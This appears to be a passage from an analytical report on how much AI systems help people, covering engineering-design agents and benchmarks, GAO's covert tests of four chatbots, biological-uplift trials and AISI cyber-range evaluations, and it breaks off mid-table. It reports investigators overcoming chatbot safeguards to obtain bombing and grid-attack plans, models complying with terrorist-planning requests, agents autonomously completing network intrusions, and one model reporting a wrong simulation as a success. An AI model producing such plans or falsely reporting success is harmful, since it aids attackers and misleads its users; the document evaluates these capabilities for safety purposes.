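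Nobody ran the most obvious baseline for the stent, Bayesian optimisation of the four dimensions that engineers would normally pick for such a study. Without it, we can't tell how much the agent's extra freedom helped.

The plate also showed that a simulator can make a design look better than it is. Tosca's best plate had a peak stress of 95.5 megapascals in Tosca's own simulation but 109.4 in a finer one, because Tosca's simulation was too coarse to capture a sharp step that Tosca had made in the hole's edge. The gap was smaller for the agents' designs, at 4 to 10%, partly because the agents could make only smooth changes to the edge and had been told that a finer simulation would be used to judge them.

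### A check with a more detailed simulation

The simulation in the stent study covered only the stent's expansion, but clinicians first crimp the stent onto the balloon, which bends the crowns the other way. A colleague at the same research centre ran one of the agent's pilot designs through a model of the whole process, including damage to the metal. A run took 17 to 39 hours, and the agent was never given this model.

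The design's strain score was 25% lower than the original's in the simple simulation and 14% lower in the detailed one, so a little over half of the gain remained. At full expansion, the design's most damaged spot had 63% less damage than the original's.

The agent's design was worse in other ways. It needed about 16% more force to crimp, and the tips of facing crowns touched when it was fully crimped. It also spread the strain over more of the metal, so 8.6% of the stent passed the level at which small internal voids begin to join up, compared with 7.0% of the original. None of these effects counted towards the agent's score. A manufacturer would have to decide whether they mattered more than the lower peak.

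The detailed model gives stronger evidence than a second run of the simple one because it includes effects that the agent couldn't have accounted for in its design. But it is still a simulation, and it used a different magnesium alloy. The team did not test the later design, with its 32% improvement, in the detailed model.

### Writing the simulation

A person wrote and checked the simulation before the agent started, so the agent did not have to. That work is a large part of an engineer's job, because a simulation can run without errors and still model the wrong problem.

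In a separate test, language models had to write the simulation themselves. The task was to shape a metal bar so that it strained as little as possible when pulled, a problem with a known best answer. GPT-6 Astra and four other models wrote a correct simulation in 10 of their 11 sessions and found the best shape in 9 of those 10.

The sixth model, Qwen 3.5, managed it in one session out of nine. In five sessions it never got a simulation of the starting design to run, though three of those took place before the researchers fixed a problem with how error messages reached the models. In the other three it accepted a simulation that measured the wrong thing and reported success. One simulation used the wrong kind of material, another applied no pulling force, and the third produced no strain.

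This is a serious problem for a beginner, who may take a finished simulation as proof that the design works. An experienced engineer would probably notice the error, because a bar under load should stretch. The stronger models avoided the mistake, but a bar is much simpler than a stent, and the study did not test whether they could set up the stent simulation.

### A compressor blade in half an hour

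*TurboAgent* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated more of the process of designing a compressor blade, a rotating blade that pressurises air in a gas turbine. A user types the required airflow, pressure ratio and efficiency. A language model, DeepSeek V3.2, turns the request into a plan and selects which specialised tools to run. A separate generative model, trained on a database of similar blades, produces the blade shapes, each described by 21 values. Another model quickly predicts their performance, and conventional simulators then check the airflow and the stress in the metal.

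The system designed 130 blades for a range of performance targets. The airflow simulation gave usable results for 124, and these generally came close to their targets. All the blades were variations on one existing type, so the test doesn't show how the system would handle a new type.

In another test, the language model searched for a better blade. It raised efficiency by 1.61% and the pressure ratio by 3.02%, and beat two conventional search methods. These figures appear to come from the quick prediction model, not a full simulation. The true gains may be smaller, because an optimiser that relies on predictions tends to pick designs whose performance the model overestimates.

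Du and colleagues say the whole workflow takes about 30 minutes, compared with several weeks for conventional design. The 30 minutes is roughly the time needed to simulate one operating condition on 30 processor cores. It excludes building the database and training the models, which a company would have to repeat for a very different blade. The several weeks is a general remark about conventional design, and no engineers designed the same blade for comparison.

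The example the paper presents as a complete design job has a more basic problem. The system recommended a blade with a calculated peak stress of 10.6 gigapascals and called this "high but manageable". Common titanium blade alloys start to deform permanently at about 1 gigapascal, and even the least stressed of the four finalists had a peak stress of almost 4 gigapascals. The cause may be a mistake in the stress simulation, such as a wrong unit or scale, in which case the blade might be fine. Either way, an engineer should have stopped to look for the error, but the system confidently recommended the blade.

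The user in that example also did more than state the requirements. After the first results, the user asked for the four best designs, and then for a comparison of specific properties that a novice might not have known to ask about, including how close each blade was to stalling.

### Engineering benchmarks

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 tasks in nine fields, including structures, robotics, control systems and electronic circuits. This range provides evidence of how widely these abilities apply, which studies of a single part can't. Each task has a program that tests the proposed design, often with the same simulation software that engineers use. A design passes only if it meets every requirement, though it can earn partial marks.

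The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the time. None of the 12 models passed any analogue chip task. The models were also inconsistent, with o3 passing all three attempts on only about 61% of the tasks it passed at least once.

Most failures came from gaps in engineering knowledge or from ignoring a stated limit, and few came from arithmetic mistakes. Feedback helped a lot. On a subset of 71 tasks, o3 passed almost 60% after ten rounds of receiving its test results and trying again. A first-attempt score can therefore greatly understate what someone with a simulator could get from the model.

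These models are now well out of date, and agents have since scored close to the maximum on some similar tests. Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *PLE* that the best agent beats the starting design or method on 97.9% of the tasks in Frontier-Eng, a set of simulator-based optimisation problems.

That paper introduced Physical-Engineering's Last Exam (PLE) in October 2026. Its 85 tasks in electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering are much closer to paid work. For each task, the agent gets a folder of project files, about 60 on average, some out of date or irrelevant. In one task, an engineer asks the agent to check part of a cost estimate against drainage drawings and write a memo that is ready to sign. Another requires a 3D model that routes cables, cooling pipes and sprinklers through an equipment hall without collisions.

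Practising engineers wrote 44 of the tasks from start to finish, and a language model marks the results against a list of criteria. AI agents built the other 41 from engineers' briefs, and engineers then reviewed them. Programs do most of the marking on these. For most of them, the formula is:

score = 0.4 × share of constraints met + 0.6 × gate × design quality

The gate is 1 if the design meets every essential requirement for safety and feasibility, and 0 if it doesn't. Design quality runs from 0, for an ordinary design that meets the rules, to 1, for the best that could theoretically be achieved. Suppose that no acceptable cable layout could cost less than $80,000, and an ordinary one costs $100,000. An agent that meets every constraint at a cost of $90,000 gets 0.44 for quality and about 67% overall. (Quality is how far 80/90 lies along the way from 80/100 to 1.)

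The formula gives ordinary designs low scores, even when a client could build them. An acceptable $100,000 layout scores 40%. A layout that meets 19 of 20 constraints scores 38%, although a client would have to reject it if the one it fails is essential. The average score therefore doesn't measure the share of jobs that an agent can do.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 50.6%, working through Claude Code, the company's software for running agents. It took 63 minutes and cost about $17 per task on average. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.3% for about $9 per task. On the 41 tasks that agents helped to build, the files Claude Opus 5.5 produced met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41% of the files met every essential constraint. These figures are more informative than the overall score because they show that the agent gets most details right but usually misses at least one essential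 requirement.

Han and colleagues also made the 41 tasks deliberately difficult. They had an AI agent attempt each one and redesigned any that it solved too easily, and engineers then made some of the tasks harder still. This difficulty leaves room to measure future progress, but it makes the benchmark a poor sample of ordinary engineering work, much of which may be easier.

Neither benchmark's main results include a score for human engineers. Every EngDesign task has a reference design that meets all the requirements, so the tasks are possible, but we don't know how often or how quickly an engineer would succeed. An engineer given an hour for a PLE task might also score well below 100%.

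### Stages of a real project

The table divides an engineering project into six stages and shows which ones the four studies reached.

| Stage | What engineers do | What the studies tested |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Decide what the product must do and which rules apply | People set them for the stent, the blade and EngDesign; PLE agents had to find many of them in project files |
| Concept | Choose the basic arrangement | The stent agent changed proportions but not the layout of rings and links; the blade system varied one existing type; some PLE tasks include layouts |
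| Analysis | Calculate or simulate performance and revise the design | All four studies |
| Manufacture | Make the product within tolerances and at an acceptable cost | Nothing was made; the stent simulation left out manufacturing tolerances |
| Test | Measure how the real product behaves | No physical tests |
| Certification | Satisfy a regulator or licensed engineer | None; some PLE tasks ask for documents that a reviewer would need |

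The evidence is therefore strongest for analysis and covers parts of the two stages before it. The stent agent wrote in its closing report that its results were "not a fracture, fatigue, or clinical validation".

Engineers often have to return to earlier stages because of problems found in later ones. If a prototype stent cracks when a machine crimps it, the team has to change the design and repeat the analysis. A better first design could avoid the need for another prototype, which may be worth far more than the hours saved at the computer. But it won't do so if the first prototype fails because of something the simulation left out.

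These studies stop before anyone has to make the product, so they can't test whether design is the easy part of a biological weapon, as many specialists in the national security survey believe.

### From capability to uplift

None of the four studies compared engineers who had an AI system with similar engineers who didn't, so they show what AI systems can do, and we can only infer how much the systems help engineers. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI-generated aircraft concepts were about as good as those of human engineers, but that also shows only what AI systems can do.

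For the stent, the natural comparison is an engineer with Tosca and 15 simulations but no agent. An engineer who thought of using uniform struts would probably have achieved roughly Tosca's 20%. The agent's best design had about 15% less strain than Tosca's uniform-strut design. An engineer who kept the original shape might have reached only Tosca's 10%, while an expert who also adjusted Tosca's settings might have matched the agent. The uplift could therefore be large or close to zero, depending on the engineer.

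The time saved is just as uncertain. Simulations took about 31 of the run's 35 hours, so by the speed-up formula, even a model that responded instantly would have shortened the run by only about a tenth. An agent saves much more if it needs fewer simulations than an engineer. This agent needed 15. If an engineer needed 45 to reach the same strain, the agent would save about 60 hours of computing. If the engineer also needed 15, it would save almost none, though it would still free the engineer for other work.

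Experts are currently best placed to benefit because they can write the simulation, choose a sensible target and reject results that show an impossible stress. A novice with the same agent gets a design and a score, but may not be able to tell whether the score is meaningful. That disadvantage will shrink if models become reliable at setting up simulations, and the results on the metal bar suggest that the better ones already are for simple problems. It will remain where the simulation predicts reality poorly, because the only way to find that out is to build the part and test it.

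## Attack planning judged by experts

Most operational plans can't be tested in the way a simulator can reveal a badly designed stent before anyone makes it. The great majority of attack plans are never carried out, and researchers can't carry one out to test it. Investigations of attackers who consulted chatbots reveal some outcomes, but only in the few cases that come to light. Researchers therefore ask experts to read a plan and judge whether it would work, and the answer depends heavily on the exact question.

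### What an expert can judge

A language model could write a ten-page plan for the library that has to move 200,000 books while staying open. The plan could include a timetable, a list of vans and a page on risks. A librarian who has managed a similar move might find it plausible, meaning that it looks like plans that have worked before. Plausibility is the easiest quality to judge. It is also the easiest for a language model to achieve, because models learn from many existing plans.

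A plan is correct if its facts are right. For example, the lift must be able to carry a loaded trolley, and the loading bay must be open on the days when the vans arrive. Someone has to measure the lift and call the building manager to check this, because reading the plan isn't enough. A plausible plan may fail because of one wrong fact, or survive several because the staff notice them in time.

A plan can provide uplift without containing any new information. If the model's plan repeats a checklist that any librarian can download, it may still save the staff the time needed to find the checklist, choose the relevant parts and fit them to this building. Novelty doesn't guarantee uplift either, because a highly original plan may not work.

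The chance of success also depends on factors outside the plan, such as the attackers' skill, luck, and defenders' efforts to stop them. Experts who call a plan viable usually mean that they see no reason it couldn't work, which is a much weaker claim than saying it probably would. If a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, an expert could fairly call every step feasible, but the whole plan would succeed only about 35% of the time.

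Judges may also mistake good writing for good planning. Language models write fluently and include the headings professionals expect, so a weak plan from a model may look better than an equally weak plan from an amateur. Hiding the author's identity doesn't remove this problem, because judges can still see the polish. Researchers can reduce it by having someone rewrite every plan in the same plain format before judging.

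### The covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, secretly tested whether chatbots would help plan attacks. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked for an investigation into how people could misuse commercial AI products. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes the results.

The investigators chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most popular platforms in April 2026 by usage statistics. After talking to experts, they settled on two scenarios: a bombing intended to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic damage. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and replaced the platforms' names with letters in the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible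 Attack Plans* (2026).

GAO randomly assigned the scenarios to the chatbots, which stopped the investigators from giving the harder scenario to a chatbot they expected to do badly. But everyone in the study had AI, so there was no control group like the ones in the cyberattack and laboratory trials, where researchers randomly chose who got AI.

The investigators' requests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, which they overcame each time. Each platform provided information that GAO considered useful for an attack in less than 12 hours. GAO checked this information through its own research, site visits and expert interviews. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO judged the plans "largely viable".

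The experts seem to have judged mainly whether the technical parts of each plan would work. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attacks on the grid would have an effect. The expert for one bombing plan was a bomb squad commander, who would be well qualified to say whether a device would work. That judgment doesn't establish whether an untrained person could build the device or carry out the rest of the plan unnoticed.

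GAO did not try to answer that question. It assessed whether the information could assist planning, and acknowledged that a real attack's success would depend on circumstances beyond the information the platforms supplied. It also changed some of its checks for safety reasons and left some instructions untested. It still concluded that malicious actors who carried out the plans "could have caused grave harm". The warning is reasonable as long as readers notice that it assumes actors competent enough to carry out the plans.

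### The errors in the plans

The checks found several mistakes. One plan was timed to coincide with a public event but had the wrong date for it. AP (2026) reports that a map showed roads in the wrong places and that another plan did not account for walls that would have obstructed the attackers.

An expert reading at a desk would probably miss errors like these. The investigators had to look up the event and visit the sites to find them. Without those checks, the plans would have looked more viable than they were, so a study that relies only on expert readers may overrate plans that depend on local facts.

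In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Walsh said the two bombing plans had no hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the grid plans had some problems. This is hard to reconcile with the wrong date, which must have been in one of the bombing plans because only they gave exact dates. Walsh may have been talking only about the technical instructions.

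A plan with a few wrong local facts can be "largely viable" for a competent group but useless to an incompetent one. A careful attacker could correct a date in minutes and would discover a wall on a first visit. Someone who trusts the chatbot completely might not check, and would then arrive on the wrong day. Checking is also riskier for an attacker than for a librarian, because other people may notice the visits and enquiries.

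### "Hours, rather than weeks or months"

GAO says that the information was not new, but that the platforms turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". GAO measured only the time taken with AI. No group attempted the same planning without it, so nobody knows how long these investigators would have needed with a search engine.

The two figures may use different units. The 12 hours is working time spent on each platform, while "weeks or months" sounds like calendar time. Someone who spends an hour on a project each evening needs almost two weeks to put in 12 hours, so a plan that takes 12 hours with AI could also take "weeks". If the unaided figure is calendar time, the saving could be much smaller than it appears.

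The investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience, MeriTalk (2026) reports. They were professionals who could recognise a useful answer and fill in a gap, so the tests don't quite show what Senator Hassan has said, that a terrorist can log on to an AI platform and leave with "a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. GAO says that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

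Finally, drafting a plan is only part of preparing an operation, so a draft produced in "hours" doesn't mean an attack would be ready in hours. GAO's audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026. Most of that time went to work an attacker wouldn't do, but an attacker would also visit sites and search for errors. As an invented example, suppose a group would need 60 hours to draft a plan without AI and another 100 hours to check it and get ready. If AI cuts the drafting to 12 hours, the group finishes preparing only 1.4 times faster, or about 1.2 times faster if the AI's mistakes add 20 hours of checking.

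The claim could still be true. Language models are quick at finding and combining scattered information, so it would be surprising if they saved an attacker no time. But we can't tell from these tests whether they save one day or two months.

### One test per platform

GAO tested each of the four platforms once and got an attack plan from every one. A single test per platform is enough to show that these chatbots don't always refuse to help plan an attack.

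A single test is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with almost any true success rate above 2.5%. If we treat the four tests as repeats of the same experiment, their four successes are compatible with any rate from about 40% to 100%. But treating them that way is doubtful, because the platforms and scenarios differed and the investigators could keep trying within each test.

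The tests can't show which platform is most dangerous either. If one platform produced a more detailed plan for the bombing than another did for the grid, it may have had the easier scenario. Even when two platforms had the same scenario, the difference could come from a question that happened to work well or from random variation in the models' answers. GAO withheld the names, which at least prevented readers from ranking the companies on this evidence.

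### The companies' objections

The most important objection for uplift came from Anthropic, which pointed out that GAO had no baseline without a model and so had not measured how much the chatbots added to what a user could already do. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring a speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation. That is a fair defence of the investigation, since Hassan had asked how people could misuse these products and not how much faster the products would make them, but it does little to justify a headline that compares hours with months.

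GAO also agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one moment, were too few for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system.

OpenAI complained that GAO did not consistently separate ChatGPT's answers from material that came from the investigators, outside research or GAO's own analysis. In response, GAO pointed to its description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

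How much a novice could get from the same chatbot depends on which parts of the plan the investigators added. Suppose a plan has 20 parts, 15 from the chatbot and five from the investigators. The novice would have nearly the whole plan if those five parts are minor, but no workable plan if they are essential. Investigators could find out by recording the source of each part and asking the experts to judge the plan again without the investigators' additions.

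OpenAI also reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and sent the underlying requests to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. OpenAI found that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and said that the newer model refused the requests behind them. Nobody outside the company has verified this. Replaying fixed requests is also an easier test than dealing with a person, who can change a request after the model refuses it.

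Three responses out of 325 is less than 1%, but such a small share of bad answers doesn't guarantee that the final plan will be poor. Most of the information in any plan is ordinary, such as travel times and opening hours, and a company would have no reason to count an answer about those as a failure. Walsh said representatives of one company told him that, of more than 300 GAO prompts, about a third had received harmless answers, a third had been refused, and a third had been redirected towards something less harmful. He replied that the investigators had still got the information they were after.

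Google said the tests had used earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had since improved every layer of its technology. Both statements may well be true, but they would apply to almost any test by the time it is published, so they can't be a reason to disregard testing altogether.

Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results. GAO has withheld its prompts and techniques from the public because they might help others repeat the exercise. This is sensible, but it prevents outside researchers from checking the tests or running the same ones on a group without AI. GAO could still share the material privately with the companies or with a government institute that tests models.

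### Earlier studies that had a control group

Two studies published in early 2024 included the comparison that GAO's tests lacked. Their results are dated because the models they tested are several generations old, but their designs are still useful.

The first study, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), asked teams to play attackers and plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts then judged how viable the finished plans were. The second study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), gave participants separate written tasks on stages of creating a biological threat and did not ask them for a complete plan.

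| | RAND, 2024 | OpenAI, 2024 | GAO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | 12 teams | 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students | GAO's investigators |
| Without AI | Internet only | Internet only | No such group |
| With AI | Internet and a language model | Internet and GPT-4 | Four chatbots, tested once each |
| Time | Up to 80 hours per person over seven weeks | Recorded for each task | Under 12 hours per platform |
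| Scoring | Viability of the whole plan | Accuracy, completeness and innovation, each from 1 to 10 | Research, site visits and expert interviews |
| Result | No significant difference in viability | At most a mild gain in accuracy | Plans "largely viable" |

RAND concluded that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack. But the study had only 12 teams, so it could have missed a real change. If six teams had AI and six didn't, and scores typically varied by 1.5 points from team to team on a ten-point scale, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be almost 2 points either way. The study would then usually miss a true gain of 1 point. One talented planner could also raise a team's score by more than a chatbot would, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to who happens to be on each team.

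The time limit also meant that RAND could not measure time savings directly. Its teams had a fixed number of hours, and the experts scored whatever they produced. If AI had helped a team finish in half the time, the team could have spent the other half improving its plan, and the saving would have appeared, if at all, as a higher score. GAO instead worked until it had a plan and reported how long that took. Testing the claim about hours and months would require both GAO's stopping rule and RAND's control group.

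OpenAI had more participants and used a finer scale. It randomly assigned access to GPT-4, separately among experts and students. With GPT-4, accuracy scores were on average 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students, and completeness rose by similar amounts. With about 25 experts in each group, a gap of 0.88 could easily be due to chance. If experts' scores typically varied by 2 points from person to person, the margin of error would be about ±1.1 points.

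OpenAI described the gain as too small to be conclusive. But according to a footnote in the study, noted by The Verge and quoted by the writer Ben Werdmuller, GPT-4 gave participants a statistically significant advantage in total accuracy when experts and students were combined. Both statements can be true, because combining the groups doubles the sample and narrows the margin of error by about 30%, so a gap that is inconclusive in each group may become significant overall. Still, with so many outcomes and groupings to choose from, one significant result is weak evidence.

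The Verge also reported that students with GPT-4 reached the experts' usual level on two of the tasks. This resembles some later trials in which AI narrowed the gap between less and more skilled people. But students' average accuracy rose less than experts' did, so the overall figures don't support the idea that novices benefit most.

OpenAI's three scores roughly match some of the qualities that an expert can judge in a plan. Accuracy is a form of correctness, and innovation is close to novelty. DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) explains that completeness meant whether an answer included every step. None of the three scores measures the chance of success, and neither would their average. An answer that gets nine steps right but omits the tenth might score 9 out of 10 for completeness, although nobody could follow it to the end. Judges could avoid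 this with a pass-or-fail gate like the one in the engineering benchmark PLE, if they agreed beforehand on which steps were essential.

OpenAI's study also recorded how long participants took and how hard they said each task was. As in the reverse engineering study, the self-ratings are the weakest measure, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

### What has changed since 2024

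The finding that language models make no measurable difference to a biological attack plan is now weak evidence about current models. It comes from 2024 tests in which people typed questions into GPT-4 and similar chatbots. Today's models have far more knowledge, make fewer mistakes and can search for information themselves.

People with AI now clearly do better on written biology tasks than people without it. Scale AI, which produces training data and tests for AI models, found that non-experts with language models did better than an internet-only group on nearly all its tasks, and better than specialists on several. Their lead often grew as they spent longer on a task. This fits the UK AI Security Institute's results for novices writing protocols.

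The exception in Scale AI's study was a long virology task for which everyone received a key reference paper. The company suggests that having the paper made the model less useful. If so, much of a model's value on such tasks may come from finding the right source, which is roughly what GAO thought the chatbots had done.

All of this work took place on screen, so the participants didn't have to obtain anything, avoid attention or deal with a plan going wrong. As with the laboratory trial, an improvement in written answers may not lead to better results in practice. No study seems to have repeated RAND's full planning exercise with 2026 models and a control group. Doing so would fill the largest gap in this evidence.

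Other tests measure only whether a model will cooperate, not how good its plans are. In 2025 Anthropic tested several of OpenAI's models and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 went along with requests to plan terrorist attacks with little resistance, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic admitted that its set-up may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

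### Lawful planning

Planners in armies, hospitals and relief agencies also find it hard to judge a plan before using it, but researchers can study them openly and have some work without AI for comparison. In the US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments, software and military crews proposed courses of action (alternative ways to respond to a situation) for simulated air operations. The software produced its options in seconds, while the crews took minutes. Some of the software's options would not have worked, but this is also true of options that people propose under pressure.

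The speed of producing options is easy to measure but can be misleading, because someone still has to choose one. Suppose software offers ten options in ten seconds, half of them are unusable, and an officer needs two minutes to check each one. Checking all ten takes 20 minutes, which is slower than a crew that spends 15 minutes developing a single option it already trusts. If the officer instead stops at the first usable option, the job takes about four minutes on average, which is much faster than the crew.

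The share of options judged viable also depends on who judges them and by what standard. One judge might accept any option that breaks no physical limit, such as an aircraft's range, while another might accept only those a good commander would consider. The first standard favours software, which can check ranges perfectly, and the second may favour crews, who were trained by people much like the judge. A fair comparison would have the same judges score both sets of options in the same format, without knowing which came from software.

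Military simulations can also play out the chosen option against an opponent. This adds other people's responses, which expert readers find hardest to judge. The result still depends on how realistically the simulation models those people, and luck may decide a single run, so researchers would need to play each plan many times.

Civilian planning allows the most direct test, because people can carry out the plans. A city moving 20 branch libraries could randomly assign staff at ten to plan with AI and staff at the other ten to plan without it, then compare how long the moves took, how much they cost and how many books were lost. Experts could score all 20 plans before the moves began. If the plans they rated highly did no better than the others, that would be a good reason to doubt expert scores for attack plans too, which nobody can test by carrying them out.

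## AI agents attacking test networks without human help

Cyberattacks are easier to test than bombing plans because researchers can build a test network and break into it. They increasingly have an AI agent carry out the attack alone.

A user's chance of success depends less on their own skill when an agent does the whole job, because they only have to start it. With a chatbot, they still have to understand its answers, act on them and notice its mistakes. As an invented example, suppose a novice succeeds 2% of the time alone and 10% with a chatbot, while an expert succeeds 50% of the time alone and 60% with a chatbot. A trial of the chatbot would find an uplift of 8 percentage points for the novice and 10 for the expert. If the same model, running as an agent, succeeds 60% of the time by itself, the expert's uplift is still 10 points but the novice's is 58, most of which the trial would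 have missed.

The novice still has to find a model that will cooperate and connect it to suitable tools and a target. If only one novice in four could manage that, and the rest worked alone, the average success rate would be about 17%, not 60%. A novice who delegates therefore needs the skill to set up the agent instead of the (usually greater) skill to carry out the attack.

### A 32-step attack

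These tests take place on a cyber range, a set of computers that imitates an organisation's network and is cut off from real ones. A range is harder than security puzzles like Cybench because the agent must work through many machines and each step depends on earlier ones. AISI built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to a full takeover. The goal is to steal data from a protected database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates the attack would take human experts 20 hours.

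AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A complete run is 32 steps, so Mythos Preview's other seven attempts must have stopped after about 18 steps on average, a little over halfway.

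Small gains in reliability at each step greatly raise an agent's chance of finishing all 32. If the steps were independent and equally hard, an agent with a 96.3% chance of success at each one would finish about 30% of the time (0.963³² ≈ 0.30). Raising the chance at each step to 98.4% would double that to about 60%, but a test of separate steps would barely show the improvement.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished one test network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, chance alone would produce a gap this wide more than one time in three. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a test network focused on industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done that before, and the earlier version had got stuck in the network's ordinary IT systems.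 The newer version's results on the two networks suggest a real improvement, but there were too few runs to be sure.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, partly because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results are compatible with the two models being equally good. That would not be a reason to worry less, because it would mean that two companies had a model that could finish The Last Ones.

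### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI had only two ranges in May, too few to plot a trend, so it instead uses a larger set of short tasks. In each task, a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a single self-contained system. AISI times human experts on some of the tasks and estimates how long they would need for the rest. It then uses these times to calculate the length of task that a model completes with an 80% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was a task that would take an expert 16 minutes.

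In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. The length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures the same thing for software tasks, imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still quoted both AISI estimates around the start of December 2026.

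Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test would give the same result whether the model's limit was 15 hours or 150.

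The estimates of human time are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and has few timings for the six longest. However, the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so the trend up to February doesn't depend on one unusual result.

When the length of task a model can complete doubles, uplift doesn't necessarily double. Suppose an attack depends on one task that would take an expert three hours, and the user can't do that task. The user gains little when the model's limit rises from 30 minutes to an hour, but may become able to carry out the whole attack when it rises from two hours to four.

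### A hardened network

AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, working with the security company SpecterOps. AISI included many recommended defences and, unlike in its earlier ranges, planted no weak path. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

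Two models solved the Zero Energy network the first time AISI used it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74% on this network. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 runs faced the same defences with the same gaps.

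The five-hour figure in the headlines comes from the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each wouldn't fit into four days one after another, so some must have overlapped. An expert who could already break into a network unaided could likewise use agents to attack several networks at once.

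AISI made the test easier than it intended by misconfiguring a router, which let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any passwords. AISI calls this "assumed compromise" in a passage that Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The mistake probably doesn't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the same range and still failed. The gap between the generations was also large in a separate test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed.

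The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' ability inside this network, since a bigger budget, better software or a skilled person guiding the agent could improve the results. But the findings don't establish a minimum for how well the models would do when attacking well-run organisations from outside, because besides the router mistake, AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and the systems lacked recent security updates.

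The NCSC's Peter Haigh similarly says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they attack can choose a weaker one.

### Eighteen models on one network

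*The Offensive Frontier* (September 2026), by the US government contractor Booz Allen, compares 18 American and Chinese models. Booz Allen scored each model on finding flaws in finished programs and on how far it got through a seven-stage intrusion, then averaged the two scores to get its Cyber Weapon Index. The table shows the top six models and one from near the bottom.

| Model | Finding flaws | Intrusion | Index | Furthest stage reached |
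|---|---|---|---|---|
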